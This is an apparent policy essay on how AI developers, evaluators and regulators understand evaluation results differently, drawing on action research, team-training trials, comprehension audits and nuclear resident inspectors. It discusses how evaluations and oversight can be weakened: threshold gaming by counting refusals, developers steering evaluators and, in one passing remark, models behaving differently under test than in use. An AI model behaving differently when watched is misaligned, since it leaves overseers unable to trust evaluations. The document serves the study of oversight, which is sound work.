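These differences don't matter for many purposes. The engineer can schedule work, the evaluator can choose better tasks, and the regulator can check whether the company kept its promise, all without agreeing on how dangerous a score of 50% is. All three would probably have reached the same practical conclusion if the model had completed 48 of the 50 tasks, or if it had completed 2 and refused none.

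At 46%, however, the shared term hides a disagreement that affects the decision. The developer, evaluator and regulator can all leave a meeting satisfied that the model is "below the threshold", although the evaluator would have advised against releasing it without stronger safeguards and the regulator is about to allow that.

The company could clarify the vocabulary with a fuller report, such as "With tools and with its filters off, the model completed 23 of 50 tasks, failed 21 and refused 6. Counting refusals as successes would put it above the threshold." To address the difference in meaning, it could add that a score below the threshold does not show that the model is safe. Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* sets the sensible standard that a regulator in one country should be able to interpret an evaluator's results from another. A common template could include lines like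 those above. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) already offers companies sample wording and blanks to fill in, based mainly on the EU's Code of Practice.

Better wording would not remove a conflict of interests, and a company with a launch date to meet could still choose the counting method that gives 46%. The regulator could prevent that by requiring the company to choose its counting method before running the test.

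## Action research on bringing out and changing assumptions

A shared form or report lets groups work together while each keeps its own assumptions. Reframing is more ambitious because it means bringing a group's assumptions into the open and trying to change them. Researchers can study it through action research, in which they help people with a practical problem and observe what follows. For example, a researcher might interview a developer's engineers and its outside evaluators, show each group what the other believes, help them plan the next round of tests, and then check whether the tests improved.

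Davidson and Pai recommended action research in 2004 to find out how much mismatches matter. Researchers who remove a mismatch may find out what would have happened without it, which they can't learn from observation alone. But few researchers have tried this. Of the eight studies of frames that Davidson and Pai reviewed, only one was action research, and it was about manufacturing teams in three companies. *Expanding Technological Frames Towards Mediated Collaboration*, by Bjørn, Scupola and Fitzgerald, describes another project, which followed a virtual learning team as it adopted software for group work. The project at VoiceTech, a business, lasted 30 months.

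### New sales software at VoiceTech

VoiceTech sold phone and internet services to small businesses in the United States. It was growing by about 30% a year and kept losing sales representatives. They visited businesses all day without appointments and then had to return to the office every evening to type in what they had done, which was one of the main reasons they quit. In September 2005 the company began moving to new sales software that could eventually let them do this from a phone.

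Young and colleagues sorted the people involved into four groups. The champions were two marketing executives who set the direction and the budget. The innovators, a director of sales operations and a marketing analyst, ran the project. The technologists were the IT managers and staff, and the users ranged from new sales representatives to the vice presidents in charge of each city. The researchers worked mainly with the innovators, in nine workshops and many informal conversations. They also drew on 32 interviews with people at all levels.

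They found several mismatches. The champions thought the software would help representatives sell more intelligently, while the representatives thought it would help managers control them. The innovators wanted to improve how the company sold, but the technologists wanted to reproduce the old system on a more reliable platform. The champions also believed that all sales reports now came from the new software, but managers were still emailing spreadsheets to each other, and the marketing analyst complained of having "three versions of what's sold".

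Most of the groups were inconsistent too. The champions wanted a world-class system but didn't want to pay for it. "We're cheap, and I don't know any other way to say it," the chief marketing officer said. The innovators wanted new features but let the IT department decide which ones to include. Representatives asked for more mobile features, though they hardly used the ones they had.

At the third workshop, the researchers presented what they had learned about each group's views and suggested nine ways to get more out of the software. They used this list to check progress in later workshops. They also advised VoiceTech to give every new representative a BlackBerry, since the weakest sellers probably needed the most help, but the company gave BlackBerrys only to selected productive representatives. In late 2006, with the researchers' encouragement, the innovators toured the sales offices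 to train representatives, hear their complaints and explain what was coming.

After the tours and further improvements to the software, 93% of representatives updated their appointments daily and nearly all recorded their sales in the system. About 40% still did not enter their daily cold calls. The champions gradually became more willing to spend money, and set up an academy to train sales staff.

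Resolving an inconsistency made one mismatch worse at first. The innovators had little to argue about while they accepted whatever the IT department gave them. Once they worked out what they wanted from the software, they found that the technologists and champions wanted something else. Similarly, an AI company's safety team might get on well with the engineers until it noticed a contradiction in its own reasons for approving a release. Anyone who measured only the disagreement between the two teams would then think things were getting worse.

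### Other explanations for VoiceTech's success

The usage figures look good, but Young and colleagues give no comparable figures from before the tours and had no comparison group. VoiceTech had offices in at least six cities, so the innovators could have visited half of them first and checked whether usage rose faster there. The representatives got training, better features and encouragement from their managers at about the same time, and any of these could have increased usage without changing what anybody believed about the software.

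The champions may also have become willing to spend because members of VoiceTech's board asked why the representatives weren't using laptops, as representatives at almost every other company were. The board's question may have influenced the champions more than any workshop did.

The original purpose of the research was to help VoiceTech keep its sales staff, but Young and colleagues do not report whether fewer staff left.

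Brett Young and Lars Mathiassen were also judging their own work, since they helped run the workshops and then analysed the results. The project was the subject of Young's doctoral dissertation, *The Role of Stakeholder Perceptions During IT-enabled Change* (2010), which Mathiassen supervised. Elizabeth Davidson, who had taken no part in the workshops, joined the analysis. This was a sensible precaution, but she had already spent years developing the theory of frames and was probably less critical of it than another outsider would have been.

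Young and colleagues compare VoiceTech with one other case, the insurance company that Davidson had studied earlier. Its project leaders had similar contradictions in their thinking, and their project never gained momentum. Young and colleagues take the contrast as support for actively managing people's frames. But the insurance company went through reorganisations during its project, while VoiceTech's groups kept a stable membership, which could also explain why only VoiceTech's groups reached agreement.

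Some of the trouble at VoiceTech could have been fixed without reframing. The champions' belief about sales reports was false, and they could have corrected it by asking a few managers to show them last week's report. Young and colleagues acknowledge that a group's assumptions can be objectively wrong, and warn that getting groups to agree on a false one may keep a failing project going.

### When reframing is persuasion by the stronger side

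Lin and Cornford (2000), in *Framing Implementation Management*, followed the early stages of an email replacement at an international bank. This was an ordinary case study, in which the researchers observed people changing each other's views but did not try to change any themselves. They describe "social translation", in which people turn public claims about a technology into something familiar, filter out other ways of seeing it, and promote their own picture of how the organisation will use it.

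The groups at the bank were an office-systems team, the users and the managers. In one passage, Davidson and Pai write that one group manipulated another's frames to win support for the technology it had chosen. Elsewhere in the review, they cite the case to illustrate how groups might recognise and adjust their expectations early in a project. Both descriptions could be accurate, because a group that has been manipulated has also adjusted its expectations, and to an outsider the result looks like any other agreement.

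Other studies suggest this is common. Lin and Silva (2005), in *The social and political construction of technological frames*, studied how an IT group brought other people's expectations of email into line with its own. Young and colleagues cite a study by Olesen in which senior administrators' views prevailed for years and limited which new systems their organisation explored.

VoiceTech's reframing was also partly a shift in power. Young and colleagues write that they helped the innovators take the lead and put the technologists in a more reactive role. The sales representatives became more favourable to the software, partly because the innovators added features that were useful to them. But the project had not corrected a misunderstanding, because the representatives' original suspicion was right. One manager had praised the reporting because "reps can't lie", and by the end managers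 could see every appointment in real time. The representatives may have considered this a fair exchange for a more convenient system.

The danger is greater in AI oversight, because evaluators often depend on the developer for access and information. Suppose an evaluator wants to test a model with its safety filters off, and the developer gets the evaluator to accept that only the filtered product matters. The developer might do this by providing logs that show how the filters perform under attack, or by hinting that difficult evaluators don't get invited back. The evaluator might give the same answers on a questionnaire in both cases, even though only the logs would have taught it anything about the product. A written record of why each side changed its mind would help to distinguish the two cases, and so would checking whether the developer ever changes its mind.

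Groups may also be able to cooperate without either side winning. Young and colleagues cite research by Azad and Faraj on a "truce frame", a negotiated arrangement that is enough for a project to go ahead. For AI, a truce might be an agreement to run the test both ways and publish both results.

### How researchers measure frames

To find out whether reframing has worked, researchers need to know what people believed before and after. Interviews can reveal this in detail, but they take a long time to analyse and are hard to compare. Several other methods are more systematic.

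In a repertory grid, people compare a set of items and name what distinguishes them, then rate every item on each distinction. An engineer comparing three tests of an AI model might say that two are cheap to run and one is expensive, while a regulator might say that the company ran two of them and an outsider ran the third. The distinctions people choose show what they pay attention to. A researcher can also supply the distinctions, which makes the answers easier to compare but may leave out whatever matters most to the person answering. According to Davidson and Pai, Tan and Hunter suggested that filling in a grid could itself help people notice assumptions they had taken for granted. If so, the first measurement is a small intervention, and researchers who measure frames before and after a workshop may attribute some of the grid's effects to the workshop.

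Multidimensional scaling turns a table of differences into a map, with similar items close together and different ones far apart. Sahay and colleagues used it to study the introduction of a computer mapping system. They interviewed people to list problems with the system, had technical experts and users rate those problems, and then used scaling to compare the two groups' views. Because the list came from the participants, the researchers were less likely to impose their own ideas of what mattered.

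Both methods record what people think better than why they think it. Ghobadi and Mathiassen try to capture the reasons by drawing causal maps. They collect interview statements containing words such as "because" or "so" and turn each into an arrow from a cause to an effect. For example, if an engineer says "we turned the filters off, so the score is higher than the public would get", the map shows an arrow from turning the filters off to the higher score. If no regulator's map contains that link, the engineer knows what to explain.

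The researcher then combines each group's statements into one map and compares the maps. One measure is density, the number of arrows divided by the number of concepts. Another is reachability, the share of all mentioned links that connect a given pair of concepts, directly or through other concepts. In the main example, a study of software developers, interviewees connected trying out new tools with successful development in 19 direct and 17 indirect statements. Dividing these 36 by the total of 236 gives a reachability of 0.15.

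Ghobadi and Mathiassen also give advice on avoiding biased answers. Their study of developers compared people who had started using social networks at different ages, but they did not tell interviewees about the comparison. When one group turned out to vary widely in age and experience, they divided it in two. A researcher who put all of an AI company's technical staff into one group might similarly miss a disagreement between the engineers and the safety team.

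Their suggestion that a denser map indicates a better understanding is less convincing, because a person with an elaborate but false theory of how a model works would also produce a very dense map. They also do not test whether an organisation that uses their method makes better decisions.

In *Initiating system innovation*, a thesis on two projects to introduce software for group work, Lin (2000) concluded that people's frames both shape their choices and result from them. Agreement measured after a decision may therefore be a result of that decision, so it is weak evidence that agreement helped people make it.

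### A small grid, and what it leaves out

Suppose an engineer, an evaluator and a regulator each rate three statements about a model from 1 (completely disagree) to 7 (completely agree). This example is simpler than a full repertory grid because the researcher supplies the statements.

| Statement | Engineer | Evaluator | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| A low test score shows that the model lacks the ability | 2 | 3 | 6 |
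| Giving the model new tools calls for a new test | 6 | 5 | 2 |
| The model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use | 6 | 6 | 6 |

The simplest way to measure the distance between two people is to add up the differences between their ratings:

- Engineer and evaluator: 1 + 1 + 0 = 2
- Evaluator and regulator: 3 + 3 + 0 = 6
- Engineer and regulator: 4 + 4 + 0 = 8

The largest possible distance is 18. On a map, the three people would lie on a straight line, with the evaluator between the engineer and the regulator but much closer to the engineer. It helps to know this before anyone writes a report. The evaluator should explain to the regulator what a low score means and whether the result still applies once the model has new tools.

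But the distances can't show who is right. The regulator is furthest from the others on the first statement, yet could be closest to the truth about a particular test if the evaluator gave the model excellent tools and it failed hundreds of times in a row. Everybody agrees on the third statement, so the distance is zero, but they may all be wrong, as Transluce's experiment with users' identities suggests.

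A smaller distance between participants' ratings after a workshop would be poor evidence that the workshop had helped. Every distance would fall to zero if the evaluator and regulator adopted the engineer's ratings. It would also fall to zero if the engineer and evaluator adopted the regulator's ratings, and then nobody would see much need to retest a model after giving it new tools.

The result also depends on which statements the researcher chooses. The engineer and regulator differ by an average of 2.7 points per statement. Adding three statements on which they agree completely would halve this to 1.3, although neither would have changed their mind. Finding out who is right about new tools requires testing the model with and without them.

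### Questioning researchers about work done by AI

Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield (2026), in *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research*, propose a way to compare people's understanding with the work itself. They worry that developers' staff may no longer understand what they are building. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google report that AI writes at least 75% of their new code, and the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam has written, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". Bodkin and colleagues also cite randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, in which developers who used AI while learning a new programming library understood it less well. If a team relies on AI in these ways, an evaluator who asks how its model works may get a confident answer that nobody has checked.

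In a comprehension audit, independent auditors choose a piece of research, such as an experiment or a change to how the company trains a model. They study the code and records, then call in the people responsible at short notice for a meeting of perhaps 90 minutes, similar to a thesis defence. The staff may use AI to find and display their work but not to answer questions. For each important aspect of the work, at least one of them has to understand what the team did and why. They don't have to explain why the model behaves as it does internally, since nobody in the industry fully can.

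The auditors grade the team's understanding as a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. After a failure, the company has to pause the release of any system that depends on the work until the team fixes the problem. The whole unit could lose its permission to release anything after repeated failures. Staff can appeal, and the company may not punish individuals for what they didn't know.

Auditors could check a random sample of the work. If teams fail to understand 25% of it, auditors would need 17 audits for a 99% chance of finding at least one failure. If teams fail to understand only 5%, auditors would need 90 audits for the same chance.

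This approach has a big advantage over a grid because auditors can compare an answer with the code. If engineers say nothing in training penalises a model's written reasoning, an auditor can check the scoring program and might catch an accident like Google's. But a team can pass while being wrong about what its results mean, because Bodkin and colleagues do not count errors of scientific judgement as failures of comprehension. The auditors may also come to share the company's assumptions, since they would first spend about two weeks learning its methods from its own materials. Bodkin and colleagues recommend rotating auditors, which should help a little.

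Nobody has yet tested comprehension audits. The two worked cases in the proposal are fictional. Claude Fable generated them, and Bodkin and colleagues edited them. The proposal's real data come from code review in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the number of human comments per thousand lines fell by 64% for code with signs of AI use and by 54% for other code. This suggests that reviewers are paying less attention to each line, but it doesn't show that they understand the code less well, or that an audit would detect a loss of understanding.

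Bodkin and colleagues propose a pilot of at least 22 audits at a leading developer, over about three months. It would take roughly 1,000 hours of auditor time and 150 hours of staff time, excluding setup. Two auditors would grade each meeting separately, and the pilot would meet its target for agreement if they agreed at least 90% of the time. Failures would have no binding consequences, so the pilot could not show how people behave when a release depends on the result.

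Bodkin and colleagues also admit that if the pilot found few gaps, they could not tell whether the staff understood their work well or the audit was bad at detecting ignorance. The auditors could partly solve this by secretly including a few teams of volunteers who had not done the work and had only an hour to read about it. If those teams also passed, the audit would be measuring how well people talk about research.

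## Trials of joint training and evidence on embedded staff

Workshops and audits depend on people explaining what they think, but people can also learn how another group thinks by doing some of its work or working beside it. In cross-training, people learn a colleague's job. In team training, people who work together practise together. In embedding, one organisation places its own staff inside another, where they learn the work while checking it. Researchers have run controlled experiments on cross-training and team training, but the participants were teammates rather than regulators and companies. The work of embedded inspectors is much closer to AI oversight, but its effect is harder to measure.

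### Learning a colleague's job

The lightest form of cross-training, positional clarification, means telling people what their teammates do. In positional modeling they also watch a teammate do the work, and in positional rotation they do it themselves. An AI regulator could similarly hear a talk about testing, watch an evaluator run a test, or run one themselves.

Rotation seems to be an effective way to cross-train teams, at least in a laboratory. In *The impact of cross-training and workload on team functioning*, Cannon-Bowers, Salas and colleagues (1998) reported this result for 40 three-person teams that carried out a simulated radar task. But teaching all team members each other's jobs takes a lot of time, so researchers wanted to know whether less training would be enough.

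*The impact of cross-training on team effectiveness* (Marks, Sabella and colleagues, 2002) reports two experiments with computer simulations, one with 45 teams and the other with 49. In both, cross-training gave team members more similar mental models of how the team should work together. Teams with more similar models performed better, and better coordination accounted for the connection. Shared mental models therefore seem to explain at least part of the gain from training. Results were inconsistent on how deep the training had to go.

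As in the earlier combat simulation, the researchers couldn't choose which teams came to think alike, so the evidence for the later steps in this explanation is weaker.

*The impact of cross-training on team processes and performance* (Sabella, 2000), a doctoral thesis by one of the researchers, complicates this result. It also covers 45 teams and probably reports the first of the two experiments. Psychology undergraduates flew missions in a helicopter simulator after learning about each other's roles. Cross-training made their mental models more similar and more accurate, but only accuracy predicted how well they coordinated. Neither similarity nor accuracy predicted how much teammates helped each other, although helping, like coordination, was associated with better performance.

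If the accuracy of people's mental models matters more than their similarity, a course for regulators should concentrate on teaching the facts about testing more than on bringing their views closer to the engineers'. A single experiment with students is weak evidence for this, but it is consistent with the earlier concern that people can agree on something false.

Another experiment was less encouraging, finding only weak support for full cross-training. *Improving Teams' Interpositional Knowledge Through Cross Training* compared full cross-training with a shorter course that covered only knowledge about teamwork, and with two control conditions. The researchers tested the teams' knowledge directly and also watched them fly.

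### Practising together

*Does Team Training Improve Team Performance?* (2008), a meta-analysis by Eduardo Salas and colleagues, combined 93 results from 2,650 teams. Training moderately improved what team members knew, how they felt about the team, how they worked together and how well they performed. The meta-analysis estimated each effect separately, so it can't show that better understanding caused the better performance. The benefit depended on the content of the training, the size of the team and whether its membership was stable.

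Deaths are a more convincing outcome than simulator scores. In 2006 the Veterans Health Administration, which runs hospitals for US military veterans, began a national training programme for its surgical teams. Each hospital closed its operating rooms for a day so that surgeons, anaesthetists, nurses and technicians could attend together. They learned methods adapted from aircraft crews, such as challenging a colleague over a safety risk. The hospitals then had to introduce checklist-guided briefings before operations and debriefings afterwards, and coaches followed up by telephone for a year.

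In *Association Between Implementation of a Medical Team Training Program and Surgical Mortality*, Neily, Mills and colleagues used data on 182,409 operations to compare 74 hospitals that had received the training with 34 that were still waiting for it. Deaths within 30 days of surgery fell by 18% in the trained hospitals and by 7% in the others, though the 7% fall could easily have been due to chance.

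The comparison looks less impressive in absolute terms. After adjustment for how ill the patients were, deaths per 1,000 operations fell from 17 to 14 in the trained hospitals and from 15 to 14 in the others. The trained hospitals started with a higher rate, and hospitals that have just had a bad year tend to improve anyway. To account for this, Neily and colleagues compared hospitals with similar starting rates and other characteristics, and the fall was still about 50% larger in the trained group. Each additional quarter in the programme was also associated with 0.5 fewer deaths per 1,000 operations.

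Training probably saved some lives, but nobody assigned hospitals to training dates at random. Regional directors ranked their preferred dates partly by how ready their hospitals were, so the hospitals that trained first may have been the best organised or the keenest to improve.

When Neily and colleagues interviewed staff at the 74 trained hospitals, only 35 hospitals reported better communication among operating-room staff. For example, staff had learned in briefings that one patient was taking blood thinners, that another needed clearance from a heart specialist, and that some equipment was missing. The study didn't test whether surgeons and nurses understood each other's work any better.

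Staff could have dealt with all of these problems without changing how they thought about surgery. They needed a fact that somebody else had, and the briefing gave that person a chance to mention it. AI testers could copy this part of the programme. Before each round of tests, an engineer and an evaluator could spend ten minutes confirming which version of the model they were testing, which tools it had and whether its filters were on.

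A randomised trial gives more reason for caution. *Cluster randomized trial to evaluate the impact of team training on surgical* (2016) studied operating-room teams from 31 hospitals that already used checklists, with some randomly assigned to get aviation-style training as well. According to a later review, *Dedicated teams to optimize quality and safety of surgery*, deaths fell in both groups and the difference between them was not statistically significant. The estimate was so imprecise that it was compatible with a large benefit or considerable harm.

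The review attributes the result to flaws in the trial, including the fact that staff and assessors knew who had received the training. This is an odd explanation, because knowing who was treated usually makes a treatment look better than it is. Perhaps the untrained teams tried harder because they knew they were being studied. It may also matter that the veterans' hospitals introduced checklists and training together, whereas the hospitals in the trial already had the checklists. If checklists produce most of the benefit, training would add little.

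The benefits may also wear off. The same review describes a study by Forse and colleagues in which surgical deaths fell from 2.7% to 1% nine months after team training, then rose to 1.5% a year later. AI evaluators would probably need refresher training more often than surgical teams, because the models they test change quickly.

Training surgical teams is one example of interprofessional education, in which members of different professions learn together. Cochrane's *Training health and social care professionals to work together effectively*, a 2013 review, found 15 studies rigorous enough to include. Seven reported benefits, four had mixed results and four found no effect. One successful programme reduced errors by emergency-department teams, and another improved the handling of domestic violence cases.

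All 15 studies compared joint education with no education. If nurses and doctors take a diabetes course together and their patients do better, the reason may be that the staff learned more about diabetes. To find out whether learning together helps, researchers would have to compare the same course taught jointly and taught to each profession separately, which none of these studies did. The Cochrane review also excluded studies that measured only attitudes, knowledge or skills, so it provides evidence about outcomes but little about understanding.

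Newer research has not filled the gap. *Interprofessional education in healthcare settings*, a review from January 2026, covers 71 studies of qualified staff, but 87% of those studies relied on people's own reports of how their practice had changed. People who have just taken a course may well overstate how much they use what they learned.

There seems to be no published trial in which regulators trained alongside the people they regulate. The hospital studies, like the earlier experiments on shared mental models, involved people with a common goal, so their results may not apply to a company and its regulator.

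### Inspectors who work at the reactor

For decades, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has placed its own staff inside the companies it oversees. According to the NRC's *Resident Inspector Program*, this began as a trial in 1974. The agency launched the full programme in 1978, the year before the Three Mile Island accident, and now keeps at least two resident inspectors at every nuclear power plant.

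Residents visit the control room, read the operators' logbooks, watch tests and repairs, and check that the company has fixed the problems it has found. They also hear safety complaints from employees and give the agency its initial assessment of any incident. They do some of their inspections at night or on weekends. The statisticians in the British fire-service study, who never met a crew, had no comparable way to learn that the records they had were false.

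The inspectors need a lot of training to understand what they see. Candidates must satisfy a board of at least three examiners, and qualified inspectors take a refresher course on their plant's type of reactor every three years. Some previously worked in the nuclear industry or in the US Navy's nuclear programme.

An inspector who spends years at one plant may start to see it as the company does. Friendship can make it harder to report someone's mistake. Familiarity can also make a fault look normal, as it did for the engineers who kept accepting damaged O-rings on the space shuttle. The NRC discourages resident inspectors from joining social activities with plant employees and requires them to disclose any existing relationships with the plant's staff or contractors. These rules might prevent friendships, but an inspector with no friends at the plant can still get used to its faults.

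The NRC therefore also limits how long an inspector can stay at one plant. In 1983 the limit was five years. In *NRC Needs Alternative to Mandatory Relocation for Maintaining Objectivity of Resident Inspectors* (1983), GAO, Congress's audit office, accepted that moving gave inspectors more varied experience and so made them more objective, but warned that compulsory moves could drive experienced inspectors to resign. Inspectors expected to lose money when they moved. GAO recommended other ways of assessing objectivity, and the NRC revised its policy.

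NRC (1997) reported that residents had less experience on average than in the past, and that the rate at which they left the programme had risen in each of the previous four years. By 2022 the limit was seven years, and *Staff Requirements* (Safford, 2025) recorded the Commission's decision to raise it to ten because posts were still hard to fill.

I suspect that the limit keeps rising partly because vacancies are easier to see than lost objectivity.

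Other US agencies worry less about long postings at one site. NRC's *Benchmarking* compares the programme with postings at five other agencies. The Department of Energy sets no time limits for its representatives at nuclear facilities, and most stay at one site for their whole career. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, whose programme is the most similar, dropped its guideline of three to five years in 2022 because it considered filling the posts more important. The Department of Agriculture sets no limit for its food inspectors, although most move to other jobs after about four years.

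The five agencies' lack of concern about objectivity is weak evidence that long postings are safe. The comparison did not test whether long-serving inspectors miss or excuse more problems. It also includes diplomats and naval criminal investigators, whose work is very different from inspecting a company's plant. Several agencies had trouble recruiting, which gave them a reason not to look for problems with long postings.

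### What a longer stay gains and loses

An invented example shows why the best limit on an inspector's time at one plant is hard to choose. Suppose a new inspector notices 50% of the plant's safety problems and reports 95% of those, so the agency hears about roughly 48% of all the problems. After seven years, the inspector notices 80% and reports 85% of those, for a total of 68%. After fifteen years, the inspector notices 85% but reports only half of them, having come to regard the rest as normal. The agency then hears about only 43%, less than when the inspector was new.

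With these numbers, a limit of about seven years would be sensible. If the inspector still reported 85% after fifteen years, the total would be 72%, and forcing anyone to leave after seven would be a waste. The NRC needs to know how quickly each rate changes, which it can't learn from the staffing problem.

An inspector from another plant could repeat some of a resident's checks without seeing the resident's results. If these visitors found that ten-year residents had missed more problems than three-year residents at similar plants, the longer limit would look like a mistake. This would be a better test than counting the problems each inspector reports, because a fall in that count could mean that the plant had become safer.

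It is also hard to say how much residents have improved safety overall, because every operating plant has them and there are no plants without them to compare. The NRC says they have "directly contributed to plant safety", but this is the agency's opinion of its own programme.

Morgan Lewis' *Continuing Its Reform Push, NRC Approves Significant Revisions to Reactor Oversight Process* (2026) reports that in 2025 the NRC began guiding inspectors to complete only the minimum number of checks that each procedure allows. The agency still assumes that it will keep at least two resident inspectors at every reactor, which shows how much it values having them there. Their objectivity remains an issue, and the NRC Office of the Inspector General (2025) investigated inconsistencies in the agency's guidance on it.

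### Outsiders inside AI companies

AI companies have begun to let outside evaluators work on their premises, but on much weaker terms. OpenAI controls how much Transluce's staff can see, and their six-week stay gives them little time to make friends or get used to strange behaviour. For now, the need to be invited back is a greater risk to evaluators' independence, and limiting the length of their stay would not reduce it.

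Companies can also change their minds about which outsiders to give access. Martino Lena points out that Anthropic did not give the UK AI Security Institute access to its model Mythos 5.1 before release, then promised a few days later to embed outside evaluators in the company. Both decisions may have been reasonable, but Anthropic made them itself, whereas a nuclear plant can't refuse inspectors.

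Hungary has proposed putting EU safety teams inside the leading AI developers. This would be closer to the NRC's model because the teams would answer to a public authority. Since August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has been able to demand documents from providers of general-purpose models and run its own evaluations. A permanent team could help the Office learn which documents to ask for. But many of the leading developers are American, and it might be difficult to make them admit European officials to offices in California.

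Martino Lena argues that access alone would not be enough, because extra experts would still be grading models against standards the companies had set. In nuclear power, by contrast, a resident inspector checks a plant against federal safety requirements, so even one who likes the staff has an outside standard to apply. An embedded AI evaluator who has only the developer's own safety policy could be completely honest and still adopt the company's view of what counts as safe.

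Many evaluators also know the companies well before they arrive. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics had singled out people at METR and other evaluators for their ties to AI companies and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find ways to do the most good. An Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. One of the lead outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack is married to Paul Christiano, who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. Christiano had previously worked at OpenAI and then led AI safety work at a US government institute that evaluates AI.

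METR replied that it takes no funding from the leading developers and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small and that people from the developers are well suited to evaluating models.

These respond well to the charge that somebody paid for a favourable result, but former employees may still share the developer's mistakes. They would know where to look for problems and which answers to distrust. Their knowledge might be most useful, and the shared assumptions least harmful, when they examine a different company.

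Evaluators from other industries may notice different things. Eric Syphard, the head of AI at the defence contractor Booz Allen, told Curi that many evaluations focus on performance and leave out critical matters, such as how often a model writes software with security flaws. Syphard may be right, although Booz Allen sells evaluations and so gains from criticising those of others.

Elon Musk has suggested that American and Chinese AI developers review each other's models. A rival's engineers would understand the technology well and have no reason to overlook its faults. But they could gain by exaggerating those faults or copying the competitor's methods. Curi reported that some people thought the competition was too fierce for the idea to work.
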